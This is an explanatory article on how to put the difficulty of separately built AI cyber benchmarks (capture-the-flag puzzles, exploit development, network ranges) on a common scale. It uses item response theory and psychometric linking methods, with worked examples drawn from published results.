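# Linking cyber benchmarks: how to put the difficulty of separately built hacking tasks on a common scale

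## Cyber task sets, difficulty measures and item response theory

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of computer-security tasks that evaluators give to AI systems, counting how many each system solves. Universities, AI companies and government institutes have each built their own, in different years and with different people as the human baseline. Linking refers to methods that put the results of two such sets on a common scale. These methods come from psychometrics, the statistics of testing people, where examiners have long had to compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam.

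A percentage score depends on both the strength of the system and the difficulty of the tasks. If one system solves 40% of one benchmark and another solves 60% of a second, the second system may be stronger, its tasks may be easier, or both, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which. The effect of the tasks can be large. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which puts AI models through a collection of security tests, reports that a single model, alias1, had success rates of 67%, 31% and 22% on three sets of hacking puzzles, and 50% on a set of simulated networks. Comparing alias1's 67% with an equally strong model's 22% on the hardest of those puzzle sets would make alias1 wrongly appear three times as good.

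### The tasks

Most of the public sets consist of capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs), which hackers also solve in competitions for sport and prizes. The solver must find a weakness in a supplied program or server and use it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) sorts these puzzles into six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. Scoring is simple, since the submitted string either matches the flag or does not, but *Cybench* acknowledges that competition puzzles are limited. They take hours or days at most, involve a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, and contain deliberately planted weaknesses.

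Exploit-development tasks start from real software with a known vulnerability and require the system to trigger it or build a working attack on it. One such set, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks drawn from open-source software, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *exploit evals* describes another benchmark, ExploitBench, which grades attempts in tiers, with stricter automatic checks for the higher ones, and gives every model the same software and a budget of 300 turns. An analyst who wants a yes-or-no result from a tiered task must first decide which tier counts as a success, and that choice makes the task easier or harder.

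In a cyber range, the system has to take many steps through a small simulated computer network to reach a goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs both CTFs and cyber ranges. Most ranges so far have had no defenders, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should add active ones. A defended version of a range would be a separate task with its own difficulty.

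### Four ways to label difficulty

The coarsest difficulty label is an expertise tier. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides cyber tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year of experience), practitioner, and expert (typically ten years or more). The institute reports that AI models succeed on apprentice tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Tiers rank tasks but don't measure how far apart the levels are, so the step from apprentice to practitioner may be larger or smaller than the step from practitioner to expert.

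An expert estimate is a judgement, often by the task's author, of how long a skilled person would need or of whether the task is easy or hard. Estimates take little effort and exist even for tasks that no tester has finished. They include any mistakes the person judging makes, and two teams may well judge by different standards.

Measured human time replaces the judgement with a stopwatch: evaluators recruit testers, give them the task and record how long the successful ones took. The AI Security Institute regards such times as more objective than the alternatives, while granting that other experts could have been faster or slower than the ones it timed and that it has only a few timings for its six longest tasks. The label is therefore weakest at the hard end, where evaluators of frontier systems most need it. (The same times underlie the "time horizon", the human completion time of tasks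 that a system solves at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.)

First-solve time, the fourth label, is the time the fastest team in a competition took to solve a task. It comes free with the competition, and Cybench is the standard example of its use. Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions and chose them so that the first-solve times rise fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a factor of 747. Zhang and colleagues also list how many teams entered each competition, and the paper's appendix sets out how they obtained the times:

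| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the first-solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest timestamp among the eight teams that solved every challenge, minus the start of the competition |
| SekaiCTF (2022 and 2023) | 12 | 981 | Automated announcement, minus the release time of the challenge |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automated announcement, minus the start of the competition |
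| HKCert | 2 | 500+ | Announcements typed by hand, with a guess at one release time |

These four measurements share a name but differ somewhat. For HackTheBox, a team that solved one puzzle quickly but failed another is not counted, so the true first solve may have come earlier. Where all challenges opened at once, the times also include time that teams spent on other puzzles. For one of the two HKCert tasks, the time depends on an assumption. The organisers announced its first solves 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. A second wave of challenges had opened at the four-hour mark and the organisers had marked the task as easy, so Zhang and colleagues assumed that it belonged to that wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the correct time would be 292 minutes.

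Within limits, first-solve times predict quite well which tasks AI systems find hard. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models from 2024 on all 40 tasks, and without step-by-step hints none of them solved a task whose first-solve time exceeded 11 minutes. The times are a rougher guide for tasks first solved in 11 minutes or less. Zhang and colleagues write that a majority of attempts at these tasks succeeded, but their table of unguided runs shows 31 successes in 88 attempts. The table also gives a reason for caution in comparing times across competitions. All eight models solved a HackTheBox cryptography task with a first-solve time of 9 minutes, but none solved either of the two Glacier tasks with the same time. With so few tasks, this could be due to topic and chance. It could also mean that the same time reflects a different level of difficulty in each competition, because the entrants and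 the timing differ.

Some researchers still treat first-solve time as a strict ranking of difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a published score of 55% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20 solved. It counts the tasks that nobody ran as failures, which gives 20 out of 42 (its list has 42 tasks, not 40), or 48%. It then assumes that the model can solve the 48% of tasks with the shortest first-solve times. This is a defensible, cautious simplification for a risk model, but a usable account of difficulty has to allow for the fact that real systems fail some tasks with short first-solve times and solve others with longer ones.

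Results also depend on the conditions of the run. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 15 steps per task. They cite a joint test by the US and UK institutes in which a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 100 steps and different agent software, solved a task with a first-solve time of 75 minutes. From here on, *system* therefore means an AI model together with its agent software (the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results), its tools and its budget. The 2024 scores are also out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have both solved every task in a 35-task subset of Cybench, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about its strongest models (*Section 3*).

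### Item response theory

Item response theory replaces the ladder with probabilities. It gives every system a number for its *ability* and every task (an *item*, in the language of psychometrics) a number for its *difficulty*, both on the same scale, and it makes the chance of success depend on the distance between them. In the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) or Rasch model, a system of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

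$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability of success is one half. The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, because the formula rearranges to $\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$. If a system has ability 1.0 and a task has difficulty 2.2, the difference is −1.2 and $P = 1/(1+e^{1.2}) = 1/4.32 = 0.23$, so the system should solve the task in roughly one attempt out of four. A system's chance of success is 73% on a task one logit below its ability and 88% on a task two logits below.

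In this model, one system's advantage over another is the same on every task. *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, derives the ratio of two systems' odds of success on any task as $e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$, with the task's difficulty cancelling out. A system one logit ahead therefore has 2.7 times the other's odds of success, whether the task is easy or hard. This makes linking possible, because two systems can face entirely different tasks and still yield comparable abilities, provided that the task difficulties are already on one scale and the model fits.

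The two-parameter (2PL) model drops the assumption that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. It adds a *discrimination* $a$ for each task:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With $a = 2$, the system in the example above succeeds 8% of the time instead of 23%; with $a = 0.5$, it succeeds 35% of the time. A high value of $a$ means that the success rate climbs steeply over a narrow band of ability. The 2PL model is more realistic, but its scale is harder to interpret, because an advantage of one logit in ability multiplies the odds of success by different factors on different tasks. In practice, the choice of model often makes little difference to the order of the systems. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on software vulnerabilities, fitted both models and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of abilities, although only 16 of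 the 20 tasks selected to administer next under the 2PL model were also selected under the simpler model.

Both models make two assumptions that cyber tasks can violate. The first is that success on the whole set depends on a single ability. *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) gives the example of a history exam with questions on government, technology and the arts, which violates this assumption but may come close enough to meeting it for the model to work. Much the same is true of a benchmark that mixes cryptography with web security. The second assumption is that, for a system of given ability, success on one task does not change the chance of success on the next. Separate puzzles can meet this condition, but the successive steps of a simulated network mostly cannot, because a system that fails the first step never reaches the second.

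Fitting an item response model starts with a table that has one row per system and one column per task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lays out the 2024 results this way, as eight rows and 40 columns, with partial credit for completed subtasks. In the yes-or-no version of the same results, 32 of the 40 columns contain only failures and one contains only successes. The model cannot place those tasks on the difficulty scale, which leaves seven that it can. Eight failures show only that a task is hard for these eight systems, so a 20-minute puzzle has the same results as the one that took the fastest team almost 25 hours. Saturation causes the opposite problem. If a system solves every task, its ability is somewhere above the hardest task, but the data give no upper limit.

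Even where the columns are mixed, there may be too few AI systems to fit the models well. Livingston puts the minimum for an adequate fit at about 150 responses per task for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model, and adds that many experts would want more. No cyber benchmark discussed here has results from anywhere near 150 different AI systems. Running each system several times gives a better estimate of how often that system solves a particular task, but adds no information about how other systems would perform.

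### Why separate fits do not share a scale

The formulas contain only differences between ability and difficulty. Add 5 to every ability and 5 to every difficulty, and every predicted probability stays as it was. In the 2PL model one can also stretch the scale. van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, write the change as

$$\theta^{*} = u\theta + v, \qquad b^{*} = ub + v, \qquad a^{*} = a/u,$$

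for any $v$ and any positive $u$. Substitution gives $a^{*}(\theta^{*}-b^{*}) = a(\theta-b)$, so the new numbers fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. With $u=2$ and $v=5$, the ability of 1.0 in the earlier example becomes 7.0, the difficulty of 2.2 becomes 9.4, and the discrimination of 1 becomes 0.5. The product is still −1.2 and the probability is still 23%. Celsius and Fahrenheit stand in the same relation.

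Software therefore has to fix the origin and the unit by convention, usually by setting average ability to 0 and, in the 2PL model, the standard deviation of ability to 1. Van der Linden and Barrett warn that this convention has a different effect in each fit, because zero is the average of whichever group took the test. For example, one laboratory might fit its task set on older systems and another might fit a different set on newer ones, with each reporting a task of difficulty 1.0. The average system in each group has a 27% chance of solving that group's task. If the newer systems are on average two logits stronger, the second laboratory's task has a difficulty of 3.0 on the first laboratory's scale, and the average older system has less than a 5% chance of solving it.

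The Rasch model sets every discrimination to 1, which fixes the unit of the scale within one fit but doesn't guarantee that two separate fits share the same unit. If the tasks in one set separate systems twice as sharply as those in the other, the same gap between two systems will be twice as wide on the first set's scale, even though both scales are in logits.

The opening example can now take a more exact form. Pretend for simplicity that all tasks within a set are equally hard. A score of 40% puts the first system 0.41 logits below the difficulty of its set, and a score of 60% puts the second system 0.41 logits above the difficulty of its own. Subtracting gives

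$$\theta_2 - \theta_1 = 0.81 + (b_2 - b_1),$$

which is one equation with two unknowns. If the second set is 0.81 logits easier than the first, the systems are equally able. If it is 1.5 logits easier, the system that scored 40% is the better one by about 0.7. Linking means finding $b_2 - b_1$ or, in the general case, the slope and shift that carry one scale onto the other. Born, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration*, call these two constants $A$ and $B$. They cannot come from the two fits alone; some task or some system has to appear in both.

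Standardising difficulties within each benchmark removes the differences in average difficulty between benchmarks, which a link has to recover. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits a 1PL model to AI agents' results on several benchmarks, then rescales the difficulties within each benchmark to the same mean and spread. This suits its purpose of predicting which tasks are hard relative to others in the same benchmark, but it does not put the benchmarks on a common scale.

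### A scale inside one benchmark

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports a Rasch fit in enough detail to follow. The benchmark tests defence. Each system receives a real code repository with deliberately inserted vulnerabilities and has an hour to find and repair them. It passes only if the attacks no longer work and the software still works. Eleven systems attempted each of the 250 tasks four times, giving 44 results per task. The fit sets the systems' average ability to zero and estimates uncertainty from 300 refits on resampled data.

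The systems fell into three tiers. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% chance of success for the top tier (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for the two systems in the middle and 42% for the remaining five. In logits, the tiers are 1.21 above, 0.45 above and 0.32 below the median task. The eleven abilities must average zero, so the median task lies at about −0.37. Adding 0.37 to every ability and difficulty would put the median task at zero without changing any predictions.

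Sixty-six tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) have an estimated difficulty above the ability of the strongest system. It can still solve such tasks, since a system should succeed in 38% of attempts at a task half a logit above its ability. But every system failed 20 of the 250 tasks on every attempt, and for those, as with the 32 Cybench columns, the fit can show only that they are hard. The estimated difficulties also depend on how the test was run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure when a model's safety filter blocks it, so a task that often triggers the filters will look harder than the repair work alone would make it.

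The figure of 66 is specific to this benchmark, these eleven systems and the one-hour limit. Another benchmark might have 30 tasks above the ability of its strongest system, and nobody could tell from the two numbers which set has the harder tasks. To compare them, an evaluator would need some overlap in systems or tasks. The same systems could attempt both sets with the same tools and budgets, or the systems that took one set could attempt some unchanged tasks from the other. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released 100 of their tasks, which makes the second design feasible. Livingston points out that two sets with no direct overlap can also be linked through a third that overlaps with each. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has used shared systems to put four cyber benchmarks on one scale.

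CWE-bench contains a small comparison of the first kind. All eleven systems took two separate sets of tasks, 100 public and 150 private, and their average success rates were 55.0% and 54.3%. Because the same systems took both sets, the similar averages mean that the sets were about equally hard for this group. Some individual systems' results changed more, with Hy4 Preview dropping from 52% on the public tasks to 44% on the private ones and Kimi K3.1 Pro rising from 42% to 48%, so a link based on either system alone would have given a noticeably different answer.

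Here the same people built both halves, with the same format and the same rules for passing. If some systems had attempted both CWE-bench and a set of offensive puzzles such as Cybench, their results would give a slope and a shift just as easily, but those numbers would not show whether repairing software and breaking into it draw on one ability or two.

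## Deciding whether two cyber task sets can share one scale

In *Linking Educational Assessments*, Mislevy (1992) cautioned against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. Psychometricians therefore classify links between tests by how the results may be used.

### What each kind of link allows

Holland's *A Framework and History for Score Linking* divides links into equating, scale aligning and predicting. Equating, the strictest, corrects for unintended differences in difficulty between versions of one test that the same organisation builds and runs in the same way. Moses's *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2025) says that after a successful equating, a score from one version can replace a score from the other for any purpose. The public and private halves of CWE-bench come close to meeting the conditions for equating.

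Scale aligning matches the scores of two different tests within one group of test-takers. The linear version converts a score $x$ on set X into a score on set Y by

$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on each set. Suppose that a group of AI systems averages 40% on X with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 55% on Y with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 60% on X is two standard deviations above average and corresponds to 85% on Y. Converting 85% back gives 60% again.

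The meaning of such a conversion depends on how alike the tests are. If they have similar content and uses, as the US college admission tests SAT and ACT do, the result is a concordance. Moses writes that a concordance makes scores comparable for the group as a whole, though not necessarily for subgroups. Examiners can also align tests of different skills. In the 1990s the SAT's owners gave its verbal and mathematical scores the same distribution in a reference group of students tested in 1990, so that students could see which part they had done better on relative to that group. Holland points out that it is meaningless to use this alignment to convert a mathematics score into a verbal one.

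Evaluators often want to compare an old task set taken by weaker systems with a newer, harder set taken by stronger ones. Schools face the same problem when they measure pupils' progress from year to year, and psychometricians call the solution vertical scaling. The tests being linked cover similar content with similar reliability but differ in difficulty and in who takes them. Moses reports that vertical scales can give inconsistent estimates of growth, partly because pupils improve most in whatever their school taught that year. AI developers who train heavily for one type of cyber task could distort a scale in the same way.

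Prediction uses the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets:

$$\hat{y} = \mu_Y + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X).$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the system that scored 60% on X has a predicted score of 73% on Y, but a system that scored 73% on Y has a predicted score of only 47% on X. Both are valid forecasts, and they differ because an imperfect correlation pulls each one towards the average. A prediction can therefore tell us that systems like these that score 60% on X average 73% on Y, with a margin of error, but it does not make the two scores equivalent.

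Many authors also use the term *calibration*. Moses avoids it because it sometimes means vertical scaling and sometimes means fitting an item response model, and a report from the National Academies likewise found the terminology of linking inconsistent. When an evaluator fits one item response model to two cyber task sets, the kind of link obtained still depends on the tasks, the systems and the conditions of the runs.

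### The requirements of equating

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set five requirements:

1. Both tests measure the same construct, that is, the same underlying ability.
2. Both tests are equally reliable, so that chance affects their scores to the same degree.
3. The conversion is symmetric: going from X to Y and back returns the original score.
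4. The conversion is equitable: a candidate of any given ability has no reason to prefer one test.
5. The conversion is the same whichever group of candidates supplies the data.

Moses adds that both tests should be given under the same conditions, such as instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids, and that their reliability should be high as well as equal. For AI systems, this means using the same agent software, tools and budget on both task sets.

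A conversion between two task sets can be unfair if one set is less reliable than the other. Suppose a safety rule takes effect when a system scores 50%, and a system has a 40% chance of solving each task in either set. It will reach 50% by luck about 13% of the time on a set of 40 tasks, but less than 0.1% of the time on a set of 285. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold would prefer the longer set, even though both are equally hard.

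*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on the five requirements, describes equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. This view has some merit when the aim is a common ability scale. Each ability estimate has its own standard error, so a short task set and a long one can share a scale as long as users check the errors, but users still cannot treat the raw scores as interchangeable.

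Symmetry rules out predicting scores on one task set from scores on the other as a way to link them, but it is otherwise easy to meet. The fifth requirement, population invariance, is the most useful in practice because an evaluator can test it with data. Relevant groups of AI systems include those from different developers, older and newer models, and models with and without extended reasoning. Human testers are another group, probably the least similar one. Moses describes all the requirements as aspirations that real tests seldom meet perfectly, so the evaluator has to judge how large a violation is and whether it would change the conclusion.

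An item response model adds its own two assumptions, which psychometricians call *unidimensionality* (one dominant ability) and *local independence* (unrelated results among systems of equal ability). In symbols, local independence requires that

$$P(\text{both solved}\mid\theta) = P(\text{first solved}\mid\theta)\times P(\text{second solved}\mid\theta).$$

A hidden second ability violates both assumptions. For example, among systems with the same overall ability, those that are good at cryptography will tend to solve several of the cryptography tasks, so successes on those tasks will cluster. Analysts can look for these clusters in the successes and failures that the fitted model doesn't explain.

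### Two puzzle collections

A difference in topic mix can make the link between two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles unreliable, even though such sets look like the easiest pair to link. For example, one AI system might solve 80% of cryptography puzzles and 40% of all others, while a second solves 40% of cryptography puzzles and 80% of the others. On a set with 25% cryptography, they would score 50% and 70%. On a set with 50% cryptography, both would score 60%. An evaluator who links the sets through the first system would conclude that the second set is easier, while one who uses the second system would conclude that it is harder.

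Mathematics made up 50% of one SAT total but 25% of the ACT total. According to Moses, this mismatch accounts for much of the difference between the SAT-ACT conversion tables for male and female students.

For puzzles, the remedy is to compare results by category, or to weight the categories equally in both collections before linking. Run conditions also have to match, because the same puzzles are effectively a different test when systems get 100 steps per task instead of 15. Saturation is harder to fix. When the strongest systems solve every task, as on Anthropic's subset of Cybench, their scores don't vary, so they can't be used to align that collection with another. The evaluator would have to link the collections using weaker systems and assume that the link also holds for stronger ones.

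### Single tasks and a multi-step network attack

A range in which every step depends on the one before can be hard to put on the same scale as single tasks, even if both call for the same ability, because the success rates of its steps multiply. Suppose an attack on a simulated network has ten steps, and one system completes 90% of the steps it reaches. It finishes the whole attack in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of attempts. A weaker system that completes 80% of the steps it reaches finishes in 11%. The systems are 0.81 logits apart on single tasks as hard as one step, but 1.49 logits apart on the whole network. A Rasch model that included the network as one more task could not fit both gaps, because it requires the gap between two systems to be the same on every task. A two-parameter model could account for most of the difference by giving the network a discrimination of about 1.8.

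Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) call this effect *amalgamation* in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. The exercise is much harder than one addition because there are more chances to make a mistake, although it requires no more mathematical ability. Anyone who attributes a low score to a lack of mathematical ability will underestimate the system.

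Scoring the ten steps as ten separate tasks violates local independence. A system that stops at step 3 has two successes and eight failures on record, but it never attempted the last seven steps. The model would still count all eight failures as separate evidence of low ability. In the extreme case, where all ten results always agree, the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

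Evaluators can instead leave blank the steps that a system never reached, or start the system afresh at each step with everything the earlier steps would have yielded. Fresh starts produce results from every system at every step, and those results fit the model better. But fresh starts also remove the need to plan across steps and keep track of earlier findings, which may be the skills the range is meant to test.

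### Puzzles and exploit development

Published scores allow a direct check for puzzles and exploit development. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results for four systems on both ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. ExploitBench covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in one program, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each vulnerability, up to 16 flags record how far an attempt got, and the score is the percentage of all flags captured. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University, and the score is the percentage solved.

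The last column of the table gives the link calculated from each system alone, which is the logit of its puzzle score minus the logit of its ExploitBench score. This difference is how much easier the puzzle set appears to be than ExploitBench.

| System | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Puzzles easier by (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 0.36 |
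| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 0.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 1.25 |

If one ability explained all these scores, the four links would differ only because of chance and the approximations involved in using average scores. They differ by much more than that. For a system that scores 50% on ExploitBench, the link from Mythos Preview predicts a score of 59% on the puzzles, while the link from GPT-5.5 predicts 78%. Dorans and Holland proposed measuring such disagreement by the root-mean-square difference between the links from separate groups and the overall link. Treating each system as a group gives a rough version of this measure. The four shifts differ from their mean by a little over a third of a logit, about three times what the reported errors would produce.

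The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 changes the most between the two task sets. Mythos Preview leads by 0.67 logits on ExploitBench and trails by 0.23 on the puzzles. The puzzle deficit has a standard error of about 0.18, so the two systems may be equally good at puzzles, and the apparent reversal is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the gap changed, because the two gaps differ by 0.89 logits, or 4.7 standard errors if all the reported errors are independent.

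The errors on the puzzle set match what 285 independent yes-or-no results would give. The error of 1.1 points on ExploitBench would require about 2,000 independent results, but 41 vulnerabilities with 16 flags each make only 656. Repeated runs may explain the smaller error, but they add no new vulnerabilities, and a system that captures one flag on a vulnerability is likely to capture others. If the flags on each vulnerability were always captured or missed together, the standard error would be almost 8 points and the difference of 0.89 would be under two standard errors. The real standard error lies between these extremes, and results for each vulnerability would let an analyst calculate it.

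The reported errors also leave out the effect of run conditions. CAISI limited each puzzle to one million tokens, with input and output weighted differently, and each ExploitBench task to 300 messages. The message limit would hurt a system that works in many short messages more than one that does a lot in each message. CAISI also switched off the external safety filters for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but left in place any tendency to refuse that they learned in training. Either the limits or the refusals could change the gap between two systems' scores without any difference in their skill.

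### Logits of average scores

Another complication is that the logit of a system's average score matches its ability, up to a constant, only if all tasks in the set are equally hard. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of −2 and half +2. A system of ability 0 solves 88% of the easy half and 12% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. A system of ability 1 solves 95% and 27%, for an average of 61%. The logits of those averages differ by 0.45, although the abilities differ by 1. The more the difficulties vary, the more this method understates differences in ability.

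The puzzle set might therefore compress differences between systems more than ExploitBench does. But compression cannot change which system is ahead, because in the Rasch model the abler system has the better chance on every task. It also doesn't explain the other results in CAISI's table, where Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by almost as much on the puzzles (0.71 logits) as on ExploitBench (0.78 logits). The discrepancy seems to be specific to GPT-5.5 and, to a lesser extent, GLM-5.2.

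The two Anthropic models give nearly the same link, but two models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI are too few to establish that the companies' models have a different balance of skills. In the table, Mythos Preview is ahead of GLM-5.2 by more than a logit on both sets, so their order does not depend on which set an evaluator chooses. CAISI's single cyber scale, which includes both benchmarks, may therefore work well enough for systems that are far apart but still mislead about close competitors.

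### What to do when one scale does not fit

The simplest response is to keep a separate scale for each skill, so that exploit-development sets, for example, are linked only to other exploit-development sets. Evaluators can still show that a system is stronger in one skill than in another relative to a named group of systems, as the SAT's owners did for mathematics and verbal reasoning. But they no longer have a single overall score, and each scale is based on fewer tasks.

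A multidimensional model keeps the sets in one analysis by giving each system two abilities:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2-d)}}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ might be ability at puzzles and $\theta_2$ ability at exploit development, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how much a task depends on each and $d$ reflects its difficulty. If the two abilities correlate almost perfectly in the fitted model, one scale is enough. Estimating that correlation requires data from many systems. Across the four systems in CAISI's table, the logits of the two scores have a correlation of 0.78, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to nearly 1, so data like these cannot distinguish one ability from two unrelated ones.

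Zhou and colleagues have a language model use written rubrics to rate tasks on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. They then measure a system's ability on each scale by the level of demand at which it starts to fail, rather than estimating abilities from the pattern of results across systems. For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its high third ability does not compensate. Using data from 15 language models, they report good predictions for tasks from new benchmarks. Their knowledge scales cover broad fields, so a cyber version would need finer ones to separate cryptography from exploit development.

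Evaluators can also keep the link but make a weaker claim about it. For CAISI's two sets, they could report that 50% on ExploitBench corresponds to between 59% and 78% on the puzzles, depending on the system used, or give a prediction with its error. Even a weaker claim needs care when the sets share no systems or tasks. When exams have no test takers or questions in common, some exam authorities match groups by background information, such as school grades or scores on another test. Simulations in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) show that this can bias the result if the groups took different versions of that other test. Matching AI systems by their scores on a coding benchmark would carry the same risk if the scores came from different versions of the benchmark or different budgets.

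The table below gives the strongest claim that is usually justified for each pair of sets. If links from individual systems differ by more than their errors can explain, the evaluator should make a weaker claim.

| Pair of sets | Main obstacle | Strongest usual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one benchmark, run in the same way | Chance differences in difficulty | Equating: a score on one half can replace a score on the other |
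| Two puzzle collections | Different topics, budgets or numbers of tasks | Concordance: scores correspond for systems like those that supplied the link |
| An older, easier set and a newer, harder set of the same type | Few systems score between the extremes on both | Vertical scale: approximate growth, without interchangeable scores |
| Puzzles and exploit development | Systems may be good at one and weaker at the other | Two scales, or a prediction with its margin of error |
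| Single tasks and a multi-step network attack | Later steps depend on earlier ones | Separate results for the network, or a prediction of how often systems complete it |

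## Choosing the shared tasks or shared AI systems that connect the sets

In an anchor-task design, a different group of AI systems takes each set of tasks, and some tasks, called anchors, appear in both sets. In common-system linking, the same systems take both sets.

Either shared tasks, called anchors, or shared systems can be used to estimate how much harder one set is than the other. If older systems solve 30% of the anchors, newer systems solve 60%, and the anchors are all equally hard, the newer systems are 1.25 logits stronger. If each group also solves half of the other tasks in its own set, the newer set must be 1.25 logits harder. The calculation is more direct with shared systems. If the same systems solve 60% of one set and 30% of the other, the second set is 1.25 logits harder for them. Using anchors assumes that their difficulty is the same on both testing occasions, while using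 shared systems requires their ability to stay the same.

### Sharing systems instead of tasks

Schools rarely ask the same candidates to take every version of an exam. Vařejková and colleagues describe two common designs for large testing programmes, one using anchor questions and the other using groups that examiners can assume to be equally able. Neither requires anyone to take two full exams. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) explain why giving everyone every version is impractical. As a test gets longer, more people drop out or start marking answers at random, and professional guidelines forbid unreasonable strain on test takers. People also improve with practice, which distorts comparisons between a first test and a second.

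AI systems don't get tired, and a system that starts each task afresh doesn't benefit from practice either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used this to put thousands of benchmark questions on one difficulty scale. Fitting an item response model to all the questions at once would have taken too much computation, so they fitted the questions in batches and used the AI models to connect the batches. For HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the procedure was:

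1. Take stored results from a public leaderboard and keep the models that answered every question. The fit used 3,467 of them.
2. Drop questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly, along with questions whose results had little relation to a model's total score. This left 5,600.
3. Divide the questions into 50 subsets of at least 100 each and fit every subset separately, which produces 50 difficulty scales.
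4. Stretch and shift each scale until the models' abilities have the same average and spread in every subset, and apply the same change to the question difficulties.

Setting average ability to zero in every fit does little harm here, because the group of models is always the same. The procedure is a good template for cyber evaluators, but their conditions would be worse. Li and colleagues linked parts of one benchmark using thousands of models with results already on file. A link between two cyber benchmarks may depend on a dozen systems that evaluators still have to run, and the two benchmarks may require different skills.

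### What limits re-running

METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, ran into several of these limits when it revised its suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had been tested on the first version. Some models were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the agent software, and METR left out others because they had been far behind the strongest models of their time. It ran two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developer retired them.

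METR's long-run trend combines old estimates for the three earliest models with new estimates for later ones. This is only safe if the revision made little difference to the estimates for weak models. There is reason to doubt this, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, the weakest models in METR's table of old and new estimates, fell by 35% and 57%.

METR had also replaced its agent software, which could have changed the results even on identical tasks. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The margins of error are wide, but in a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. On the enlarged suite, the three models METR tested this way had nearly the same horizons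 with either version. An evaluator who links two sets by comparing an old score on one with a new score on the other could therefore mistake the effect of a software change for a difference in difficulty.

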